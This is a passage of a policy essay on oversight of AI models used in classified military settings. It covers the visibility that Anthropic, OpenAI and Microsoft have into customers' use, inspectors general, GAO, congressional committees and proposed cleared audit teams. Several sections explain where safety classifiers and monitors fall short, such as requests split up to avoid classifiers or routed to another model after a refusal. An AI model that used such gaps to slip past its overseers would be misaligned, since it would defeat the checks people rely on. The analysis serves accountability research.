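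*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that AI suits continuous supervision because it is complex, changes fast and could cause great harm, and because only three to six US companies work at the frontier. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Assigning 20 people to each of six AI companies would take 120 people, and fees from the companies could pay for them, as is standard in banking. The supervisors wouldn't all need to be based on site. British bank regulators tend not to station staff permanently at banks, and the essay proposes that AI supervisors visit a company's offices mainly for work that requires access to the internals of its models.

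Capture is a more serious objection to supervision than to most regulation, because supervisors have wide discretion and work largely in secret, so outsiders can't easily see when they have been lenient. Wills lists remedies from nuclear power and finance, including rotation at least every five years, cooling-off periods of several years, a devil's advocate, and several agencies with overlapping duties. He also recommends examining one issue at every company at once. This would work well for AI, because a supervisor who asked each company what share of its agents' activity went unmonitored would quickly notice an unusual answer.

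Finding 120 qualified people would be difficult because AI companies pay much more than governments, and the nonprofits that already do this work are short of staff. Permanent teams would learn on the job, as bank supervisors do, but in the first few years they might miss what an experienced evaluator would catch. Employees may also say less to an official than to a researcher they regard as a colleague.

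A government with staff inside AI companies and the power to block their products could also abuse its position to punish a company it disliked or demand favours. This is a realistic worry in the United States, where Amodei is, according to Basu, a "MAGA bogeyman". Wills acknowledges that supervisors sometimes have real power with limited accountability. A narrow legal remit, published reasons for each order and a quick appeal to a court would reduce the danger, though a right to appeal is of little use to a company afraid to annoy its supervisor.

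These objections are weaker if the law guarantees access but the observers come from outside government. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board Congress created in 2002 to oversee company auditors after the Enron scandal. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might gain business from such a system but would also have to answer to it. If the same body assigned evaluators to companies and paid them from a common levy, a company could no longer choose a lenient evaluator or dismiss a critical one. The body would still need some experts, but far fewer than a government that staffed every team itself.

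## What an AI supplier can see inside a military network

The supplier of an AI model has the best chance of any outsider of seeing anything inside a military network, and it may also have set limits that it wants the military to respect. A law that guaranteed evaluators access to AI companies would not get them into such a network. In 2026, Anthropic said it could see nothing of the Pentagon's use of its models, while OpenAI said it could see enough to check whether its limits were being respected.

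### One request in four set-ups

Suppose an intelligence analyst uploads 40 intercepted messages and asks a model which of 12 people is organising the others. The model picks one, the analyst copies the name into a report, and a week later an officer uses the report to decide whom to follow or attack. The supplier forbids using its model for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. To check whether the request broke those rules, the supplier would have to know who the 12 people are and how the military used the name.

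How far the supplier can follow the request depends on how it delivers the model:

| Set-up | Where the request is logged | Who can read the log | Who may speak of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model handed over to an air-gapped network | On servers that the military or its contractor runs | Cleared military and contractor staff | The same staff, who may send the supplier feedback without the secrets |
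| A supplier-run cloud with its own safety stack | In the classified cloud, with an extra record if a classifier flags it | The military, and the supplier's cleared staff if the contract lets them | Cleared staff, but only to cleared people who need to know |
| Cleared supplier staff on site | In the military's system, though the staff may also see it on a screen | Anyone with the right account, which may not include the supplier's staff | Cleared staff, under the same restriction |
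| A contract promise alone | Wherever the customer chooses, or nowhere | The customer | The customer; the supplier can discuss only what has become public |

The supplier sees the most when it runs the cloud itself, because every request passes through its software. Staff on site see far fewer requests, but only they might hear what the officer did with the name. In both set-ups, an engineer who finds that the military has broken the supplier's limits may be unable to tell the executives who would decide whether to cancel the contract, unless those executives also have clearances.

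Actual agreements combine these set-ups. Anthropic handed over a model and relied on a contractual promise, while OpenAI's agreement includes a cloud, staff and contract terms.

### Anthropic and Claude Gov

From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The best public account of what information reached Anthropic is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

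Anthropic therefore had no technical means to enforce its contractual ban on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so secrecy alone doesn't explain why it lacked those means. A clearance lets a supplier receive classified information without obliging anyone to share it.

The dispute began when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excludes a company from work on national security systems.

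To justify the label, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. On 17 March he told the court that this was reasonably likely. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk in new versions of the model. Axios reported that in April Anthropic told a federal appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility into Claude, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed it. According to Newsday, the filing was meant to answer some of the court's questions. The government's lawyers later conceded in the California case that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update, although the Pentagon and its cloud providers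 test every new version before use.

Anthropic's denial that it had a back door is credible, despite the company's obvious interest in making it, because the Pentagon had the model, the servers and every reason to disprove it, yet gave up the argument. The denial is also an awkward admission, because it means Anthropic could not have told whether the Pentagon was keeping to the two limits the company fought hardest for. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), when a Bloomberg reporter asked Dario Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

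A supplier can still influence a model it cannot see. The refusals Anthropic trains into Claude remain in place on the classified network, and the appeals court noted that they had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Refusals also produce feedback. When a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, Anthropic learned of it and helped fix the problem. But this feedback is one-sided, since customers will complain when a model refuses too much but have no reason to complain when it complies too readily.

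Without logs, a supplier can only ask questions, and even that can be risky. An Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors, once questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The court record doesn't show what worried the executive. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael's memo nevertheless listed the question among the reasons for treating Anthropic as hostile, which may discourage other suppliers from asking.

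#### The lawsuit and Claude's replacement

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the label in two courts. On 27 August, the district court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim and found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk.

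On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* summary. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The exclusion remains in effect for now.

The Pentagon has meanwhile moved most of its classified work to other models. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael put the share at about 90% on 10 September and expected to finish by the end of that month. The work on Maven, a Palantir-run system that the military uses in targeting, had moved months earlier. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) still doubted in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. They cite reports from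 March of difficulties in removing Claude, which don't contradict Michael's later figure. But that figure comes from an official with a stake in the dispute, and Anthropic can't check whether anyone is still using its model.

### OpenAI's claim that it can verify its limits

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of the order against Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI runs and updates the safety stack, cleared engineers help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also "in the loop". OpenAI wrote that this architecture would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

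This is a much stronger position than Anthropic's. If a user openly asks for something forbidden, a classifier can flag the request, and OpenAI can improve the classifier when it misses one. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. A company that runs the cloud should be able to verify this fairly easily by checking which organisations have accounts.

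The red lines themselves are harder to check, partly because the contract language that OpenAI published is narrower than the red lines:

| Red line | Published contract language | What OpenAI would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | The system shall not be "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of US persons | Who the people in the data are, and what the user intended |
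| No directing of autonomous weapons | It will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | What the military did with the output, and which rules applied |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | It will not take decisions that need a human decision-maker's approval under the same rules | Whether a person really reviewed the output |

The prompt does not reliably contain any of the facts in the last column. In the analyst's request, the intercepted messages may not reveal whether anyone is American, and the officer's decision comes a week later in another system.

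OpenAI separately argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. This is persuasive for a drone that must keep flying when it loses its connection, but less so for a model that draws up a list of targets in a data centre, since the military could load the list into an autonomous weapon afterwards.

The contract also permits "all lawful purposes", so its limits depend largely on the law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI says the contract holds the military to the standards in force when it was signed. In the published passages, however, the only policy with a specific date is a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, and the clause on human control refers only to "Department policy". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concludes that the deal allows any use the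 government considers legal. That is a little too harsh, because on 2 March OpenAI added language on tracking Americans with commercially bought data, a practice that existing law may not forbid. But the new language prohibits only "deliberate" tracking, and a classifier cannot determine whether tracking is deliberate.

#### Who reads the flags

Even a good classifier leaves human reviewers with a lot of work. Suppose users send a million requests a month and 100 of them break a rule. If the classifier flags 80% of those and 0.1% of the rest, it will flag 80 violations and about 1,000 innocent requests. At ten minutes each, reading all 1,080 would take 180 hours, which is more than a full-time job for someone with a clearance. For many of these requests, the reviewer would also have to ask the military who the people mentioned were, so OpenAI would no longer be verifying anything independently.

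The embedded engineers could fill some of this gap. A contract amendment that The Intercept obtained in a lawsuit provides for OpenAI to send engineers to combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, and to other "warfighting support settings". They might well learn there what happens to the model's answers. But their job is to help the military use the system, so they would be reporting on colleagues whose success they share. The cleared safety researchers are better placed to observe, but OpenAI's post doesn't specify what they may read, whether they work on site, or whom they may tell if they find a violation.

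The amendment has a section called "System Oversight" that may settle these questions, but the government redacted all of it. Outsiders can't tell whether the section gives OpenAI the right to read flagged prompts or gives the Pentagon the right to oversee OpenAI.

The same records raised doubts about the safety stack. One document describes models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer first confirmed that this was one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Pentagon and OpenAI now both say it was a draft. OpenAI says it rejected the language, which may be true, but even by its account the Pentagon asked for such a model. The corresponding passage in the agreement for classified networks is also redacted.

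In an internal memo that later became public, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just taken over his company's business, and the phrase is unfair because the system could catch careless or blatant misuse. Still, OpenAI's word "verify" is too strong, because its classifiers can verify what users typed, but its red lines are mostly about why they typed it and what they did next.

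#### What OpenAI could do about a violation

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms. The appeals court's decision against Anthropic makes termination riskier. The law's definition of a supply chain risk includes manipulating a system to "deny" its operation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow something, even without bad intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that a contractor would become a risk simply by being "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

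CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, so it has reason to stress the danger. But the reasoning seems to apply more strongly to OpenAI than to Anthropic, since OpenAI can block requests. OpenAI could reply that the Pentagon agreed to its safety stack. If the decision stands, a supplier that discovers a violation will have to consider that it could lose all its military business by enforcing its terms.

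### Google, xAI and the effect of several suppliers

The Pentagon had similar prototype agreements with Google and xAI from July 2025. Under them, the companies could receive briefings on missions and threats, and would give the Pentagon feedback on its AI plans. Google was also to lead seminars on responsible use. A supplier can learn from such briefings how the military intends to use a model, which helps in designing safeguards, but the briefings don't record how the military has used it.

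The Intercept found no oversight section in the records it received on Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon signed such agreements with seven companies in May, including Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Hegseth told officials in January to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so these agreements probably contain one.

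Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Using several makes sense for the military, but it means each supplier can learn even less. If OpenAI's safety stack refuses the analyst's request, the analyst may be able to send it to xAI's Grok instead. OpenAI would have a record of the refusal but would not see that another model had answered. A supplier's clean record is therefore weak evidence of what the military does with AI as a whole.

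The military also has an incomplete view of these systems. Toh and Mullins point out that it mostly rents them, which limits its ability to control and oversee the models and data behind its decisions. A full check requires both the supplier's knowledge of how the model works and the military's knowledge of what it is for.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In 2025 Microsoft employees protested against the company's work for the Israeli military in Gaza. In May Microsoft said it had interviewed dozens of employees as part of a review and had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud and AI services to harm people there. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry did on other companies' clouds.

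On 6 August, the Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on an enormous scale. They drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people at the company and in Israeli intelligence. The recordings were in Microsoft's own cloud, partly in the Netherlands, so the blind spots that Microsoft had acknowledged in May do not explain why it missed them.

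Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the defence ministry. The investigators relied on Microsoft's business records, including accounts, internal documents and messages, because its privacy commitments prevented them from reading the customer's data. The records confirmed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not access.

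Running the cloud is therefore not enough to show a supplier how it is used if the supplier has promised not to look inside. That promise is reasonable, since few hospitals or banks would use a cloud whose owner read their files. But Microsoft had the business records all along. A sudden demand for storage from a surveillance agency doesn't prove misuse, but it is a good reason to ask what the storage is for. A supplier could look for such changes without reading any files.

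Microsoft could act on what it learned because it controlled the servers, whereas Anthropic could not have done the same with a model on someone else's network. But the Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Cutting off a customer ends the supplier's part in the work, but the work may continue somewhere the supplier cannot see.

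### What a supplier can and cannot verify

A supplier can verify more about its own product than about anything else in the network. When it runs the cloud itself, it knows which version of the model is in use, whether the safety stack is on, which organisations have accounts, and how much they use the model. Cleared staff can also plant test cases to check the classifiers.

On an air-gapped network, the supplier has to ask the military for information about the model. It could have the military calculate a hash of the model file, then compare that with the hash of the version it delivered. This would show whether anyone had retrained or replaced the model. But the military could send back the expected hash without checking the file, so the result is only the military's attestation unless one of the supplier's cleared staff watches the calculation.

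A supplier can count flagged prompts and, if the contract allows, read them. They are good evidence of open misuse but do little to rule out hidden misuse, because users can split up a request, leave out its purpose or use another company's model.

Suppliers could get more of this evidence without learning many secrets. Claude Gov's monitor already produced risk scores, and the Pentagon could have given Anthropic a quarterly count of the high ones. A count released some months late would reveal little about any operation, but a sharp rise would give the supplier a reason to ask questions. The contract should also protect the supplier's right to ask, so that a question cannot later be treated as hostility. If the supplier has staff on site, those who review flagged prompts should not also help the military use the system. These reviewers should be able to report violations to at least one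 cleared executive and one government official.

No arrangement of this kind would let the supplier verify purpose, operations or downstream use. That evidence is in the military's files, and inspectors general and legislative committees have a much stronger claim to see those files than any company does.

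## Oversight of classified AI by officials cleared to see it

Government overseers with the right clearances can see files that no supplier could demand. In principle, they could follow the analyst's request from the log to the report, and ask the officer what happened to the person named in it. But they can publish little of what they learn, so the public gets a general verdict and very little evidence to judge it by.

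One example is the missile strike that Amodei could not answer questions about. It hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation into the causes. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed. The Pentagon has not released the review, so outsiders can't tell how large a part AI played or which system was involved.

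Secret oversight deserves more trust if the overseers have:

- a legal right of entry, so that the host cannot stop inviting them
- access to the logs themselves, and not only to briefings about them
- technical staff who can tell whether a log is complete
- someone to report to in secret who can stop the use or cut its funding
- a public summary detailed enough for outsiders to notice when oversight has lapsed

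No US body clearly has all five for military AI.

### The Pentagon's inspector general

The Department of War's Office of Inspector General (OIG) audits the department from inside. By law, its staff have access to any people and materials they decide they need. They can also subpoena witnesses outside the government, which would include a supplier's engineers.

The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* lets the Secretary of War stop an inspector general's audit that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, if the Secretary decides that national security requires it. The inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days, and the Secretary then has another 30 days to give reasons. If the Secretary had stopped an audit on the day the Iran war began, Congress might have waited until 29 April for the reasons, three weeks after the first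 ceasefire.

The president can also remove an inspector general. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, along with more than a dozen others. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

The office's most relevant recent work is a joint evaluation of Maven, the targeting system, with the inspector general of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images. The two offices announced the evaluation in September 2024 and finished it on 10 February 2026, 18 days before the war. The report is classified, and the public entry for Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* lists one recommendation, with "Report is Classified" in place of its text.

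The NGA's inspector general disclosed more about the same evaluation. NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) has a one-page summary of it. The evaluators found that the NGA had made significant progress in bringing Maven into use but had no formal process for setting priorities among its AI capabilities, and they recommended creating one. Publishing this evidently did no great harm, which suggests that the Pentagon's entry could have said more.

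Even the full report may not cover what an observer would ask about. Its objective was to assess how effectively the NGA had adopted and fielded Maven, not whether officers check the targets Maven suggests. The NGA also runs only the part of Maven that analyses images. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, note that Central Command, which ran the war, used Claude through the Maven Smart System. The evaluation probably covers little of that use.

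Department of War OIG's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) is the office's first quarterly report on the war and covers April to June. It has sections on costs, losses, munitions and diplomacy, but none on targeting or AI. In its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a memo from late June, the office announced that it would check what officials had done about the recommendations in five earlier reports. Two of those reports are classified, and another two are about quantum technologies. The project won't examine how the military used AI in the war.

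### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so the Secretary cannot order it to stop an audit. The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* lets GAO obtain the agency records it needs and sue if an agency refuses. But GAO cannot sue over records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Much of the material behind a targeting decision is intelligence, so this exception could cover a large part of what GAO would need.

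GAO can still request access to intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Should Not “Categorically” Deny GAO Access to Intelligence* describes a Pentagon directive that requires officials to consider each request individually and to have legitimate grounds for refusing it. The intelligence agencies have a history of resisting GAO. In Senate testimony, McClanahan (2023) quoted an old GAO complaint that the agencies' resistance had "greatly impeded" GAO's work for the intelligence committees.

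GAO publishes far more about military AI than the inspector general does. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, from 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon governs its AI. Officials had counted 378 uses by February, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that they thought the real number was probably higher. Unlike other federal agencies, the Pentagon does not have to submit an inventory of its AI uses.

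GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Four said their offices had not identified any operational risks. GAO warns that ten cases can't represent the whole department. The offices also reported these answers themselves, in the summer of 2025, and the seven may not have carried out the monitoring they described.

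The Responsible AI Division, the office meant to supervise the Pentagon's use of AI, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

GAO's report also shows that the department has changed what it means by responsible AI. Under the January 2026 strategy, responsible AI includes using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Cleared overseers normally check whether officials follow the law and the department's own rules. They may have no reason to check whether officials follow a supplier's limits, such as Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans, unless those limits are in a contract.

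### The Pentagon's own testers

The Defense Department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether weapons and other systems work in realistic conditions. The director has a legal right to the department's test data and reports to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense. In December 2024 the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), its civilian positions fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. The office had 173 programmes to oversee in 2025, nearly six for each remaining civilian position, counting administrative ones.

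A Secretary can weaken an overseer considerably without refusing any of its requests. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office's staff reported that after the cuts they had to assess programmes in fields they did not know. A halt in work on a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The office also lost some of its secure workspace, which made classified programmes harder to oversee. Hegseth said the cuts removed redundant work, and GAO agrees that they streamlined some processes.

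Testers are also not suited to checking for misuse, however many there are. They find out whether a system works, mostly before the military relies on it. A model that passes every test can still help someone do something forbidden.

### Congressional committees

The armed services and intelligence committees can call witnesses, issue subpoenas and refuse to fund a programme. This gives them more power than any auditor, but they normally need a majority to use it, and a committee controlled by the president's party may not want to investigate a war the president is fighting. Members also have few cleared staff with the technical knowledge to examine a log, and the administration can withhold documents and force a long dispute over executive privilege.

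The Constitution shields members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. Colleagues can still punish members who disclose secrets, and officials may tell those members less afterward. Disclosing secrets this way is a last resort for a serious abuse and is unsuitable for routine reporting.

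Much of what the public has learned from Congress about military AI has come through GAO. The Senate Armed Services Committee requested GAO's reports on responsible AI and on testing. Such reports work well for questions about staffing and policy, but a committee that wanted to know what the model recommended before a particular strike would have to demand the records itself.

### Two British cases

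The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) checks how British intelligence agencies, police forces and other bodies use surveillance powers. The commissioner, a senior judge, leads the office, and its inspectors visit the agencies, read their records and question their staff. The law requires agency staff to give inspectors information and access to systems. People who disclose information to the commissioner for this oversight do not breach a duty of confidence, which gives them much clearer protection than employees at AI companies have. The commissioner reports each year to the prime minister, who must publish the report but may remove passages that would harm national security.

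This arrangement is stronger than most, but it missed a serious failure at MI5, the domestic security service. MI5 kept intercepted data in computer systems without proper controls on copying and deletion. Senior staff knew of the problem well before they told the commissioner in February 2019. In the meantime, judges approved surveillance warrants based on incorrect assurances from MI5. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014 to April 2019.

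Inspectors visited MI5 regularly during those years, but they concentrated on whether it had good grounds for its warrants and looked much less at where the data went afterwards. Once they knew about the problem, they inspected MI5 within weeks, and IPCO has since made data storage a regular part of its inspections.

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in 2010 to look for security flaws in equipment that the Chinese company Huawei sold to British telecoms networks. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but the staff had high-level British security clearances, and from 2014 a board led by a senior British cybersecurity official oversaw their work and published annual reports.

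The staff could read the source code Huawei's programmers wrote, but phone networks run software that Huawei built from that code. To show that the two matched, the centre had to repeat the build and compare the result with the software in the networks. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that this was very difficult. In its 2019 report, the board said it could not be confident that the code the staff had examined was the code in use.

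The centre still found many flaws, and its reports were unusually frank about Huawei, which was paying for the work. The government decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from 5G networks, after new US sanctions on the company's chip supply. But nine years after the centre opened, its cleared experts could not fully establish what they were reviewing, even with access to the source code.

#### Matching a tested model to the one in use

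Matching AI models is easier in one respect, because the weights are a file that needs no build process. Observers can compare hashes of the tested and deployed copies. But if the military has compressed the model to run on smaller computers, the hashes will differ even though nobody has done anything wrong. Observers then need to watch someone repeat the compression, or at least test the compressed version separately.

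The weights are also only part of the system. Two copies of the same model can behave very differently if one is told to list every possible target and the other is told to list only those with recent evidence. Observers should record the hash of the weights and the versions of the instructions, filters, connected databases and software tools. Every log entry should include these version numbers. Otherwise, observers who test the system in March may not know whether their results apply to a strike in April.

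Cleared officials can also run the same few hundred test cases on the live system and on a reference copy. AI models often give slightly different answers to the same question, so officials have to compare the results statistically. If the reference copy refuses 30 of 200 forbidden requests and the live system refuses only 2, the two no longer match.

### Military exemptions and defence bills

General AI laws don't provide this kind of access. The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the operator is an army or a company. If a police force later uses a military system for ordinary investigations, the Act applies to that use. The supplier of a general-purpose model also still has duties under the Act for the version it sells in the EU. But none of this lets a European official see what an army asks the model to do. The Council of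 Europe's convention on AI, which is open to countries outside Europe, also excludes national defence.

The EU made the exclusion because its treaties leave national security to member states. Military AI must still comply with the laws of war, and many states have a duty to review new weapons before using them. They carry out those reviews themselves and seldom publish them.

In the United States, Congress sets most rules for military AI through the annual defence authorisation act. The act for the 2025 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to report to Congress each year, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act told the Pentagon to create a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models. These measures give Congress more information, but it comes from the Pentagon.

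The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is still a bill. Its 8 December text includes a section on deputy directors for the testing office and the availability of the office's annual reports. Hegseth's reorganisation had eliminated senior deputy directors there, so Congress may be trying to restore some of the office's capacity. Other sections would create a shared store of test data and a pilot programme on data security for AI systems. These could improve testing, but none would give outsiders a right to examine how the military uses a model after it has passed testing.

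### A cleared team for a targeting-support model

Congress could create such a right. Suppose it required a team of cleared observers to check a model that recommends targets. Their one task would be to test the claim that an authorised officer checked up-to-date evidence for a recommended target before each strike on it.

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, with help from Maven, and 13,000 in the first month. An oversight team of 12 might have eight case reviewers with experience in targeting or intelligence, two engineers, a lawyer and a head. It would belong to the inspector general's office, which already has cleared staff and a right to records. Its members would take no part in targeting, and their careers would not depend on the command they observed.

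#### Log access

For each target, the team needs a file that connects the model's recommendation to what people did with it. The file should contain the prompt, the version numbers, the intelligence and its date, the recommendation, the name of each reviewing officer, the times when that officer opened and approved the recommendation, and the result of the strike.

Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the military, as Toh and Mullins point out, so the contract would have to require Palantir to record these details and give the team access. The team would receive its own read-only copy of the records and regular hashes of the original.

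Munitions records provide an independent count of strikes, because logistics staff keep them so they can replace what the forces fire. If the records show a strike that has no target file, the team asks for the file.

#### Sampling

If each reviewer can finish three files a day, eight reviewers can read 480 in a month of 20 working days. They might divide them as follows:

| Strikes to sample | Files per month | Reason |
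|---|---|---|
| Random selection from all strikes | 240 | Gives an estimate for the whole campaign |
| Targets near schools, hospitals or homes | 120 | Mistakes are likely to kill civilians |
| The fastest approvals | 80 | The officer may have accepted the model's answer without checking |
| Strikes followed by reports of civilian harm | 40 | Someone already suspects a mistake |

Dividing the files this way makes it harder to rule out violations across all the strikes. If reviewers recognise 80% of violations and find none in the random group, as many as 200 of the 13,000 strikes could still have broken the rule. Using all 480 files for the random group would reduce that to about 100. The division still seems worthwhile, because failing to check the other groups would do the most harm.

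The team should use current civilian maps to find the targets near schools, because the military's target database might contain the same outdated information that caused the mistake. A team relying on the database would miss any school it lists as a barracks.

Staff rotas provide another check. If an officer needs ten minutes to review a target, 1,000 targets take about 167 hours, enough to occupy seven officers for a full 24 hours. If only two were on duty, either officers had reviewed most of the targets in advance, which the time stamps should show, or the reviews were very short.

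A time stamp can't show whether the officer was thinking. The team could learn more about this in training exercises by adding targets with obvious faults and counting how many the officers reject. It must never do this during real operations, because someone might strike one of the added targets.

#### Reporting and public output

If the team sees that an apparently unlawful strike is about to happen, it should immediately call the commander and the command's senior lawyer. It should report other suspected violations to the inspector general within a day. Each month, it should send a secret report to the Secretary and to the House and Senate armed services committees at the same time, so that the Secretary cannot delay the committees' copy.

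Every six months the team would publish a short table in the same format: how many files it requested, received and read, how many lacked evidence of a proper check, how many times the system's version changed, and whether anyone had restricted the team's work. The military already announces how many targets it has struck, so most of these figures would help an enemy very little. The Secretary could withhold a figure, but the table would have to show that it was withheld. Because the format would stay the same, the public would notice if the team received 480 files in one month and 50 in another.

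#### The weakest point

The Secretary's power to stop the team is the weakest point of this design. The Secretary directs the forces that the team observes, and target files are full of the operational plans and intelligence that the law allows a Secretary to withhold from the inspector general. Congress could require notice within three days instead of 30 and make the team publish the date on which its work stopped. It could also exempt this team from the Secretary's power, although the president might veto the change or claim constitutional control over military secrets. If the Secretary stopped the team anyway, a majority in Congress would have to be willing to issue a subpoena or withhold money during a war to restart its work.

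## Verification between rival states at secret sites

A rival state cannot subpoena the Pentagon or cut its budget, so it can get inspectors into a secret site only by agreement, and it usually has to admit the other side's inspectors in return. No two states have such an agreement for military AI, but states have had them for missiles and nuclear material. Those cases show how much a country can prove about a secret site without opening it, and how quickly it can stop providing that proof.

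### The gate at Votkinsk

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had assembled one type, the SS-20, at a plant in Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. The plant would keep assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed and which looked very similar from the outside, so the Americans wanted to check every missile that left.

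According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from the US inspection agency's official history, up to 30 American inspectors could live beside the plant and watch its exits day and night for up to 13 years, but they could never go inside. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.

The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, governed what happened at the gate:

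1. Soviet officials declared any shipment large and heavy enough to contain an SS-20 or its longest stage.
2. The inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle that came out, but had to let the smaller ones go without looking further.
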